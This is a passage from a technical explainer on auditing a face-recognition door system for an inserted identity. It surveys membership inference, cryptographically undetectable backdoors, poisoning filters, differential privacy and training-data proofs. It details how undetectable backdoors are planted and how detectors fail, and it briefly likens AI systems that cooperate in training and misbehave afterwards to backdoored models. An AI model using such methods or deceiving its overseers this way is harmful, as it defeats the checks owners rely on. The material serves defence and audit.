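A reference model could remove many of the false faces. It was trained on the same 500 employees, so it would probably also accept most of the faces that only seem to belong to an employee. It should reject a good likeness of the outsider. If it accepted 89% of the false faces (the middle result of the three tests), 11 of the 100 would remain for a person to check. Ho and colleagues did not test this use, and real classifiers may have peaks of very different heights. A company that only wants a secure door can install the reference model and skip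 the search, but inversion would be worthwhile if it also wanted to know who had got in.

Template systems are easier to invert because each entry in the table is the embedding of one face. *LBFTI* (2026) and *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) both start from a leaked template. The attacker in *LBFTI* feeds many other photos through the face recognition system, records their templates, and trains a second network to turn templates back into faces. An auditor who finds an unexplained 501st entry could use this method to get a picture of the person. The method does not help with a two-class classifier, which stores no templates.

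### Testing a named suspect

Membership inference tests whether a particular person was in the model's training data. It is the reverse of model inversion, because the auditor already has photos of the person.

If the suspect's photos open the door, the suspect may have been added to the training data or may only be a wolf, someone who easily matches other people's records. A wolf's photos were never in the training data, so an auditor could use a reliable membership test to tell the two apart.

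A face network places the embeddings of each person's photos in a tight cluster, but the clusters may be looser for people it has never seen. To test for this, the auditor computes embeddings for several photos of the suspect and averages the cosine similarities over all pairs. An unusually high average suggests that the person was in the training data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) notes that the photos need not be the ones used in training.

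Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, measured how strong this signal is. They trained 180 face networks, varying the network size, the training penalty, the training length and the number of people in the data (from 1,000 to about 206,000). The number of people mattered most. The more people a network was trained on, the less those people differed from strangers, presumably because the network became better at grouping photos of anyone.

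Öztürk and Marcel also found that an unfair comparison exaggerates the signal. If the strangers' photos vary more in pose or age than the training photos, they are further apart for that reason alone. The company would therefore need to compare the suspect with people who were certainly not in the training data and whose photos come from the same camera. Comparing a suspect's badge photos with internet photos of strangers could make an innocent person look like part of the training data.

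Earlier studies reported high accuracy on a few models. According to Öztürk and Marcel, FACE-AUDITOR was up to 99% accurate on four models, using only the similarity scores that a system returns for chosen sets of photos. MINT, a white-box method that reads a network's internal activity, was up to 90% accurate on three, but it tests whether a single photo was used in training, rather than a person.

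Even 99% accuracy would be too low for a search among the general public. Suppose a test flags 99% of the people in the training data and 1% of everybody else. In a city of a million people, it would flag about 10,000 innocent residents along with the outsider. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* raises the same problem, since the people in the training data are a tiny share of those who could be tested. The test is more useful after checking faces against the door system has shortened the list of suspects. If a scan of the city leaves 100 accidental matches and the outsider, the membership test would flag about one innocent person and very probably the outsider. The error rate might be higher in this group, because a network that accepts a stranger by mistake may also respond unusually to that person's photos in other ways.

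The signal may also be absent from the company's classifier. The networks in the 2026 study were trained to tell every person in the data apart, which rewards tight clusters of each person's photos. Training a two-class classifier doesn't directly reward keeping one employee's photos together, only putting them on the right side of the threshold. Before testing the suspect, an auditor with white-box access could treat the second-to-last layer's outputs as an embedding and measure how close together each employee's photos are. If they are no closer together than those of comparable strangers, the test cannot provide evidence about the suspect.

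Even if the test works, a positive result may have an innocent explanation. The suspect may be a former employee who left after the last training, or may have been in the random set, although the door would then normally reject that person.

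## What has been proved about tampering that no test can detect?

A better detector might catch a tampered model that another one misses. To show that every possible test would fail, cryptographers describe detection as a game and prove a limit on how well any player can do. Most of their results concern a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a customer. Such a supplier is a more powerful attacker than someone who bribes an employee.

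### The detection game

A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, gives a tester either a clean model from the normal training procedure or a tampered one. The tester must decide which it is. Guessing is right half the time, so researchers measure a test by its advantage over guessing:

advantage = |P(tester answers "tampered" | tampered model) − P(tester answers "tampered" | clean model)|.

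A test's advantage equals |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that the test is correct. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. A test that flags 60% of tampered models and 55% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05 and is right 52.5% of the time.

The game has a black-box version and a white-box version, in which the tester also gets the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a tester who has the weights can also run the model on any input.

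Detection also depends on the tester's computing power. Tampering is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time has a tiny advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. By the strictest standard, the advantage must be negligible, which means it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 divided by any other fixed power of n. These proofs all assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in polynomial time.

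Statistical undetectability limits how well any test can detect tampering, even with unlimited computing power. The limit is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each model's probability under clean training and under tampering. Suppose clean training can produce only three models, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and tampering changes these to 48%, 30% and 22%. The distance is 0.02. The best test flags only the third model, so it flags 22% of tampered models and 20% of clean ones, an advantage of 0.02. As the earlier argument about honest training showed, the distance for an inserted identity is zero if the clean models come from a company that really employs the outsider.

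### A backdoor that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definitions of undetectable tampering in machine learning. In its example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm adds a hidden mechanism that approves any application after a slight change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, and can sell the use of this mechanism to applicants. The paper proved that a supplier can add such a mechanism to any classifier and that the bank cannot find it by querying the classifier.

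The mechanism relies on digital signatures, which the owner of a secret key can create and anyone with the matching public key can check, but which nobody can feasibly forge without the secret key. The tampered classifier gives its normal answer unless one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. To find an input that it answers differently, a tester without the secret key would therefore have to forge a signature.

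If one input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a billion years would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of finding one. The theorem also covers searches smarter than random guessing. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

An inserted identity has no such protection. A single photo of the outsider reveals it, and a computer checking 1,000 faces a second could test 8 billion in about 93 days. Such a scan would face the same obstacles as scanning a city, but would produce about 800,000 innocent matches instead of 100.

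The mechanism in the signature result is visible to someone who reads the model. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) applied the result to image classifiers and put the signature checker in a separate block beside the network. An auditor with the whole program could see the checker but could not find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that watching other people use the backdoor does not help anyone create a new working input.

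### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of model, the random-feature network. It computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))),

where the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and changes only how the program draws its random numbers. The supplier can then flip the classifier's answer on any input by adding a secret pattern to it.

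No polynomial-time test can distinguish this classifier from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about arbitrary lattices are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. One of the problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. The researchers gave a similar construction for another network with one layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

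This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other input.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported building this backdoor with standard scientific software. They compared the weights and answers of tampered and clean models and detected no difference. They proved nothing new and did not reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems. By default, their program also drew its random numbers from an approximation of the distribution the theorem covers. This is good evidence that a supplier could build such a backdoor without special tools. The evidence that nobody could detect it still comes from the 2022 proof, because a few failed tests cannot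 rule out a better test.

### Extensions to deep networks

Face recognition networks have many layers, and training adjusts all or most of them. Three papers from 2026 try to extend the white-box result to deeper networks.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves the strongest guarantee of undetectability. It covers networks whose first layer condenses n input numbers into m, using random weights that training leaves unchanged. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The later layers can be of any depth, but a small change in their input must cause a small change in the output, and a large change must cause a large one. Under these conditions, a supplier can plant a backdoor while keeping the total variation distance between clean and tampered models to roughly √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. If a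 million input numbers are condensed into 100, this distance is about 0.01, ignoring that factor and a constant.

The bound is nearly exact, because summing the squares of the first-layer weights gives an advantage of about that size. The sum tends to be slightly lower in a tampered network. A company that tests one network would learn almost nothing from an advantage of 0.01, though a cryptographer would not call it negligible.

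Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets its owner add a secret pattern to any input while keeping the output almost exactly the same. Under lattice assumptions, nobody without the pattern can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The 2022 random-feature backdoor lacks such a guarantee, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that someone without its key can efficiently find changes that work even better. But their own backdoor would not let a chosen outsider pass as an employee, because two people's photos do not differ by exactly the secret pattern. Their experiments were small. In one that used pictures of clothing, the embedding of an altered boot picture was much closer to the original's than the embedding of a different boot was.

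In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues worked with ordinary trained image classifiers. Their attacker adds a faint signal to the last layers, along secret directions that each involve only a few of the layer's inputs, and covers it with random noise. The proof compares this model with a reference model that has the noise but not the signal. To tell them apart, a tester would have to distinguish pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction. Researchers call this problem sparse PCA detection and believe it is hard when the direction involves few coordinates and the extra variation is small enough.

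The proof has two weaknesses. It shows that the advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof also uses a reference that no normal training procedure would produce. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise barely changes the classifier's answers, so a sound detector should pass the reference as clean. But a cautious buyer could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the proof does not cover whether the buyer could recognise that noise.

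The measured results suggest a simpler way to catch the attack. The researchers tested three networks on three collections of images, with ten runs for each combination:

| Images | Network | Accuracy of the reference | Accuracy with the backdoor | Success of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
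| | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The tampered ConvNet and ResNet-18 lost about 6 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while the reference's accuracy varied by only about half a point between runs. A tester who knew the reference's usual accuracy could often spot the tampered version by counting errors on ordinary pictures. The tampering in these particular networks was therefore detectable, which does not contradict the theorem because the theorem describes what happens as layers become very wide. Tampering in ViT-Small was much harder to detect this way. Across all nine combinations, three published detectors,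 including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12.

The backdoor of Eggen and colleagues, also from May, uses a direction that the network has already learned. For example, a network that classifies ships and trucks must learn a direction that separates the two, and the attacker strengthens the network's response along that direction. The researchers conjecture that no practical test can detect this, but they have not proved it. They acknowledge that a strong tester could estimate the direction, because it comes from the network's own boundary between two classes.

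The experiments covered two networks, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, on everyday and medical images, with 16 combinations of network and classes. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of pictures, and Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. But the clean networks were often vulnerable to the same trigger. One of them classified 91% of cars as trucks when the trigger was present, compared with 95% after tampering, so the backdoor added very little in that case.

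None of the white-box proofs covers a typical door classifier that a company trains from start to finish. None of these three papers includes tests on face recognition.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A tester who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still be able to recognise the input that sets it off. The model pairing system described earlier works this way. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when such a defence is possible, using a different game:

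1. The attacker chooses a clean yes-or-no function f from an agreed family, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. The referee draws one input x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function f* from the same family. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and must say which. The defender can read the function and draw further random inputs.

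The attacker cannot choose x*, and without this rule the defender could be unable to detect the tampering. Suppose each function in the family admits exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, the clean function could admit x* and the tampered one could admit some other random input. The defender would then see a function that admits one random input and rejects x*, which is also random. A clean function paired with a random input looks the same.

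Whether the defender can win depends on the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs, d, to which functions in the family can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "admit everyone taller than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because t can be chosen to admit or reject any one person, but no t admits the shorter of two people and rejects the taller.

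With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from them. If the sample is small enough, it will probably contain no altered inputs, and if d is small, it will still be large enough to learn from. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input.

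### One inserted face in this game

Suppose each input is one person, and the family contains every list of up to 501 people to admit. Its VC dimension d is 501, because the lists can admit any subset of 501 chosen people, but no list can admit 502. If inputs are drawn at random from all 8 billion people, adding the outsider changes the decision for one person in 8 billion, so ε is 1 in 8 billion. Then dε is about 1 in 16 million, and the defender can win almost every time.

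The defender can win the game by flagging everyone the system admits. A random person is one of the 500 employees only about once in 16 million draws, so this rule is almost never wrong in the game. It would be useless at a door, because it would stop every employee as well as the outsider.

A more realistic distribution would draw half of its inputs from the employees and half from everyone else. Each employee then accounts for 0.1% of inputs and appears about ten times in a sample of 10,000. The defender can flag anyone who is admitted but never appeared in the sample. This rule would wrongly flag a given employee in about 1 in 22,000 samples and miss the outsider in about 1 in 1.6 million.

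To draw that sample, however, the defender must already know who the employees are. If the employee half came from the company's photo folder, the outsider would also appear in the sample about ten times. As with a reference model, the sample must come from photos checked against the authorised list.

Real classifiers can represent far more than lists of 501 people, and their VC dimension may be in the millions or billions. With a VC dimension of 24 million, dε would still be only 0.003, but at 8 billion it would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing better than guessing.

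The general method also takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every family that a program can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can flag inputs that need unusually many questions, provided that all inputs are equally likely. But no efficient defence exists for general programs of realistic size if one-way functions exist and an attacker can scramble programs so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two that behave identically. This last result relies on the attacker scrambling the program, which a bribed employee who only adds photos does not do.

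Christiano and colleagues were interested in AI systems that might cooperate during training and misbehave when they detect that it is over. Such a system resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is the signs that training has ended. They note that the comparison is imperfect because nothing makes that trigger random. They also doubt that a defence based on learning would help, since learning would have produced the misbehaviour.

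### How well the theorems fit a bribed enrolment

A random trigger is a fairly natural assumption for an inserted identity, because the outsider did not choose a face to suit the network and the same bribe would work for almost anyone. Most of the other assumptions fit poorly. The attackers in the cryptographic proofs control the training program, its random numbers or the finished weights, while the bribed employee only adds photos to a folder. Those attackers also need to change inputs by exact amounts. The outsider doesn't need to change anything, and exact changes would be difficult to make to a live face in front of a camera.

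The difficulty of finding the outsider therefore does not depend on the theorems. A fast way to forge signatures and solve lattice problems would let testers find many of these backdoors, but it would not make an inserted identity any easier to find. An auditor who has the authorised list and a photo of the outsider can expose the insertion with one query, however hard lattice problems are.

The remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss do not help much either. A supplier could give the customer a mathematical proof that it ran the training program correctly, with random numbers that the customer can trust. At the company with the bribed employee, the program did run correctly, so the proof would be valid even though the system admits the outsider. Another remedy is to average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This can cancel the effect of a small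 secret pattern, but the outsider's photo contains no such pattern. In the toy classifier, if the alterations lowered the cosine with the training photos from 0.7 to 0.65, the outsider and an employee would both score about 0.60 and get in.

The theorems matter much more when a company buys its classifier from a supplier. The company cannot rule out a signature backdoor by querying the finished model, and for some kinds of network it cannot rule out other backdoors even by reading every weight. It can avoid this risk by training the classifier itself with software it trusts, but then its own staff handle the training photos, and one of them could take a bribe.

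## Can the training data be checked, or made safe against one bad entry?

If the company still has its training photos, auditors can find the outsider mostly by counting the different people in them. They need a face recognition network from another supplier and the authorised list, with a photo of each employee from the personnel department. The bribed employee should have no control over the network or the list.

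The network turns each of the 10,020 authorised photos into an embedding, and a program groups the photos whose embeddings lie close together. The program should find 501 groups, while the list has 500 names.

About 50 million pairs of photos show two different people. At a false match rate of one in a million, about 50 of these pairs would match by accident. If the program merged two groups whenever one pair matched, it could combine dozens of employees and miscount the people in the photos. It is safer to merge two groups of 20 photos only if most of the 400 pairs between them match. Identical twins on the staff would still end up in one group.

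The program can also split one person's photos into separate groups. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm, slightly above the middle of NIST's rankings, that missed 1.08% of true matches between border photos at the same false match rate. A blurred photo may match none of the person's other 19 and form a separate group. Auditors can sort out these photos by eye, but a group of 20 clear photos that belongs to nobody on the list is harder to explain as a matching error.

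Comparing the number of photo groups with the number of employees can miss the outsider. If one employee joined after the engineer collected the photos, the folder contains 499 employees and the outsider, which makes 500 groups for 500 names. Auditors should therefore match each group to the personnel department's photo of a particular employee, and look for any groups or names left unmatched. They need the employee list from the day of training, because some people may have left since.

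### Photos under an employee's name

A two-class classifier ignores names, so the outsider's photos have the same effect if they are in an employee's folder. If one employee's folder also contained the outsider's 20 photos, the average cosine over all pairs of photos in that folder would be 0.34 instead of 0.7, using the toy example's values, which is easy to notice.

If 20 folders each contain one photo of the outsider, the average cosine between photos in each folder falls only to 0.63, which poor lighting could also cause. Auditors should therefore also compare each photo with the rest of its folder, because the outsider's photo will have an average cosine of 0 with the others. Grouping all the photos without regard to folders puts the outsider's 20 photos in one group, as the 501st face.

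### Blended photos

A morph is a photo blended from two people's faces. An employee's folder could contain morphs of the employee and the outsider instead of ordinary photos. If a morph's embedding lies halfway between those of the two people, its cosine similarity to a new photo of either is only 0.49, and a toy classifier trained on 20 such morphs would reject both people.

Morphs are a greater risk in template systems, where one stored photo may be enough to gain access. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures the share of morphs that match both people at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a 2026 presentation by NIST's Mei Ngan, which found that leading developers' algorithms had become much more accurate on ordinary photos over seven years but were still almost as vulnerable to morphs.

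Comparing the photos in a folder with each other won't expose morphs if every photo is a morph of the same two people. In the toy example, these morphs have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, just like ordinary photos of one person. Auditors can spot the problem only by comparing them with a photo from another source, which gives a cosine of 0.49. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) advise investigators that a score between the usual ranges for photos of the same person and photos of different people may indicate a morph. They warn that ageing, injury and poor image quality also lower scores.

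Software for detecting morphs also works more consistently with a second photo. According to NIST, the best single-image detectors find up to 100% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1% if they were trained on morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, they can find well below 40%. The best detectors that compare the image with a genuine photo find 72% to 90%, whichever software made the morph. At a false alarm rate of 1%, checking one photo of each of the 500 employees would produce about five false alarms, few enough to retake those people's photos.

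### Filters that remove odd data

Some filters try to find bad training examples without any outside information. Jagielski and colleagues tested four of them against their attacks on subgroups:

- TRIM trains a model, drops the examples with the highest penalties, and repeats this until its selection stops changing.
- SEVER drops examples that pull the weights in an unusual direction.
- Activation clustering groups the network's internal outputs for each class and looks for a suspicious cluster.
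- Spectral signatures gives each example a score for how far its internal outputs stand out from the rest of its class.

These filters can detect little that is unusual about an inserted identity. Once the network has fitted the outsider's photos, each adds about 0.01 to the penalty, the same as an employee's photo. If the network's internal outputs form a separate cluster for each person, the outsider's photos form one of 501 clusters.

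The results were mixed even on the subgroup attacks, although TRIM and SEVER were given the exact number of false examples. In four groups of faces, each with twice as many false labels as true ones, the attack alone raised the error rate by 24 to 48 percentage points. TRIM eliminated the increase in the worst-hit group, but in another group the increase grew from 24 to 26 points. With SEVER, an increase of 17 or 18 points remained in every group.

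The other two filters did worse. The last two columns show how many percentage points the attack added to the subgroup's error rate:

| Filter | Data | False examples found | Training data removed | Added errors before filtering | Added errors after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Faces | 100% | 25.7% | 22 | 19 |
| Spectral signatures | Faces | 45% | 15% | 22 | 29 |
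| Activation clustering | Film reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 51 | 48 |
| Spectral signatures | Film reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 51 | 52 |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance on the reviews, since removing 15% of them at random would have found about 15% of the false ones. Activation clustering found every false face label, but it removed so much good data that the subgroup gained little. If it removed the same share of the company's authorised photos, the company would lose about 2,600, the number that 130 employees supplied.

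A filter can also remove correct examples. Jagielski and colleagues added 30 false examples to a group of 20 true ones in artificial data. The model fitted the false majority, so TRIM treated the true examples as the attack and removed them. Similarly, if the random set contained a few correctly labelled photos of the outsider, a filter might delete those.

In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to recognise poisoned photos, then added noise to the photos it flagged. This kept the attack's success rate to at most 20% and reduced face recognition accuracy by no more than 2.4%. But the attack relied on a hidden patch in the training photos, and the outsider's photos contain no patch.

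### An impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learners have no automatic defence. Their proof assumes that the data fall into k separate groups, that the learner knows each example's group, and that there are two possible labels. This learner gives each group its most common label, so it decides locally, like the learner that Gupta and colleagues studied.

Suppose the training set has n examples divided into k groups. The smallest group has at most n/k examples. The attacker copies them, reverses the labels on the copies and adds the copies to the data. Both labels are now equally common in that group, and nothing in the data shows which labels are the original ones. According to the theorem, an attack of at most n/k examples leaves the learner with less than an even chance of keeping its original answers. Strictly, equal numbers produce a tie, and the attacker needs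 one more false example to break it.

The attacker often needs far fewer examples than the general limit of n/k. The paper's illustration has 1,000 examples in five groups, so the limit is 200. The smallest group is expected to make up 1% of the data, and 20 added examples are enough with a probability above 99%. An outsider who is not in the random set has no true labels to outvote, so one photo is enough for a learner of this kind.

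Some linear models fit these assumptions, and so do nearest-neighbour methods, which classify an example by the training examples most like it. Experiments give some evidence that neural networks fit them too, but there is no proof. The attacks never reduced a subgroup's accuracy to zero, so real networks don't behave exactly like the learner in the theorem.

The theorem applies only to defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully labelled set of extra data could get around it. The company's authorised list serves as that extra data.

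### Limiting one person's influence

A company could also leave the bad photos in place and limit how much any one person's photos can change the system. Differential privacy, a standard from privacy research, defines such a limit exactly. It compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes an additional person. In the user-level version, the difference is all of that person's photos, not just one. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible trained models,

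P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less one person's photos can change the probability of any outcome. The number δ allows for rare exceptions.

Let S be the set of models that admit the outsider. Suppose the chance of admission is 1 in 10,000 if the outsider's photos are not in the training data. For the photos to raise it to 99%, the formula requires

0.99 ≤ exp(ε) × 0.0001 + δ.

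If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(9,900), or about 9.2. At smaller values, the guarantee limits the outsider's chance of admission:

| ε | Highest possible chance of admission, starting from 1 in 10,000 | Starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 9.2 | 99% | 1% |

With ε at 5, the door would almost always reject the outsider. But the same limit applies to anyone whose photos are added to the training data, whether or not they are authorised, so it also covers new employees and each of the 500 current ones. If an employee would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in without their photos in the training data, adding them could raise that chance to at most 1.5%. Admitting employees 99% of the time would require an ε of at least 9.2, and at that value the guarantee no longer rules out admitting the outsider 99% of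 the time too.

Limiting the influence of each photo protects less than limiting the influence of each person. If someone has 20 photos, the ε for that person can be 20 times the ε per photo. An ε of 0.46 per photo looks strict, but it can add up to 9.2 for the person, which is enough to allow a 99% attack success rate.

### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each training example's influence by splitting the data. A fixed formula uses only the example itself to assign it to one of k parts. The company would train a separate classifier on each part and combine their predictions by vote. Adding one example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

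This gives a guarantee for each decision. If 90 of 101 classifiers vote to reject a person and 11 vote to admit them, the gap is 79 votes. Each changed vote narrows it by two, so 39 added examples cannot change the result.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against nine added images on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, 20 on road signs, and more than 500 on handwritten digits. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such voting protects against attacks with or without a trigger.

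With 101 classifiers, the system at the company's door would reject the outsider, whose 20 photos can reach at most 20 of them. Almost all of the other 81 would vote to reject. But each employee also has only 20 photos, so the system would reject the employees too. With 15 classifiers, a person's 20 photos would reach about 11 on average, which is a majority. But if those 11 could learn to recognize an employee from one or two photos each, they could learn to recognize the outsider as well.

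Voting works for handwritten digits because each part of the training data contains many examples of every digit, and one person's sevens help a classifier recognise another's. But other employees' photos do not show what employee 217 looks like. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers, but the outsider's photos would be used in just as many classifiers as an employee's.

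*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general form of this trade-off. If even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular case right, then with N training examples no defence can tolerate more than N/n bad ones, up to a constant factor. Suppose the classifier needs 11 photos of an employee, as in the toy example. Each employee supplies about one in 5,500 of the 110,000 training photos, so a random sample would need about 60,000 photos to include 11 of that person, which makes N/n about 2. If the conjecture is right, no defence could guarantee the correct decision about that employee against more than a few bad photos.

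### Retraining from the approved list

A reference model avoids this trade-off. Somebody outside the original photo team takes new pictures of the 500 people on the authorised list and trains the model on these pictures, using the usual procedure and random set. New employees can still get in once they are on the list.

To find the outsider, the auditors can run the 10,020 old photos through the reference model. If it wrongly rejects 0.5% of employees' photos, it will reject about 50, spread over many people. It should also reject all or nearly all of the outsider's 20 photos, which would give the auditors a face to investigate without searching a whole city for it.

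To filter out chance disagreements, the auditors can train several reference models and investigate only people whose photos most of the models reject. The models might also reject an employee whose appearance has changed a lot since the old photos, and a new picture should show whether that is the reason.

This comparison and the face count both work only if the old folder still contains every photo used in training. If somebody deleted the outsider's photos after training, the folder contains 500 faces and passes both checks, while the old classifier still admits the outsider. Installing the reference model ends the outsider's access, but it does not show whether anyone tampered with the old classifier.

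### Proving which data a model was trained on

Someone may have cleaned up the folder after training, so auditors need evidence that the old classifier was trained on the photos they are looking at. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the proof of training data, a procedure in which a developer shows an auditor which data produced a model. With high probability, an honest account must pass and a false one must fail, even if the developer has a lot of time and computing power to prepare the false one.

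The simplest way to check that a model was trained on the declared data is to repeat the whole training and compare the weights. Small differences between hardware prevent an exact match, so auditors may have to repeat the training in segments, starting from saved copies of the weights, and accept small differences in the results. Choi and colleagues considered repeating everything too expensive for large models, but a company that uses a small classifier to control a door can probably afford it.

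They also developed tests that need as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. A model fits examples especially well just after training on them, so an auditor can check whether each copy of the model saved during training fits the data that the developer claims to have used at that point. The developer must also derive the order of the examples from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset, so changing a single bit of the data would produce a completely different order.

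These tests are better at detecting missing data than extra data, because an auditor cannot test a model on examples nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of other text to one segment of a language model's training, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed the addition. But they acknowledge that their method does not detect small additions and so cannot find inserted backdoors. The outsider's photos are a small addition, at about 0.02% of the company's data.

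*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that can detect much smaller additions by recording every training step. For each step, the software stores fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after, then links these records in a signed chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change in the weights. An auditor can later check whether a given example was in the training data.

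Suppose the company's records leave out the outsider's 20 photos. One pass through the data takes about 860 batches of 128 photos, and about 20 of these would contain an undeclared photo and so have a false record. If the software repeats 1% of the steps, it has only an 18% chance of catching at least one false record in one pass. After 50 passes there are about 1,000 false records, and the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 23,000.

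Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, not face classifiers. By repeating only 1% of the training steps, the method detected almost every addition large enough to count as effective poisoning in earlier research. Training the 2-billion-weight model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate a protected part of the recording software. Its fingerprints match only exact copies of the data, so checking a new photo of the outsider would not reveal the 20 old ones.

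Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could do the same without showing the auditor any photos. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first publishes fingerprints of the dataset and the model's weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, which could in principle be the number of different faces among the authorised photos.

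Such proofs are slow because they must cover every calculation in training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists zkDL among several systems that have made progress. Liu and Sharma cite a time of less than a second per step for zkDL on a network with 10 million weights, but consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. At one second per step, 50 passes through the company's data would take about 12 hours, so these proofs might be feasible for a small door classifier.

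As with a supplier's proof of correct training, an honest record from the company with the bribed employee would pass any of these tests. The record only shows that the classifier was trained on the folder of 10,020 photos, so nobody can show the auditors a version without the outsider's photos instead. The auditors still have to count the faces and compare them with the authorised list. If someone has also added the outsider to that list, they will find 501 faces and 501 names, and the comparison won't expose the addition.

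## Which safeguards stop a single bribed employee?

Comparing the faces in the folder with the authorised list works only if the bribed employee can't change both. That depends on how the company adds people to the list and who handles their photos. Government identity registers have the same problem on a much larger scale, and several criminal cases show how insiders got around the checks.

### Real cases

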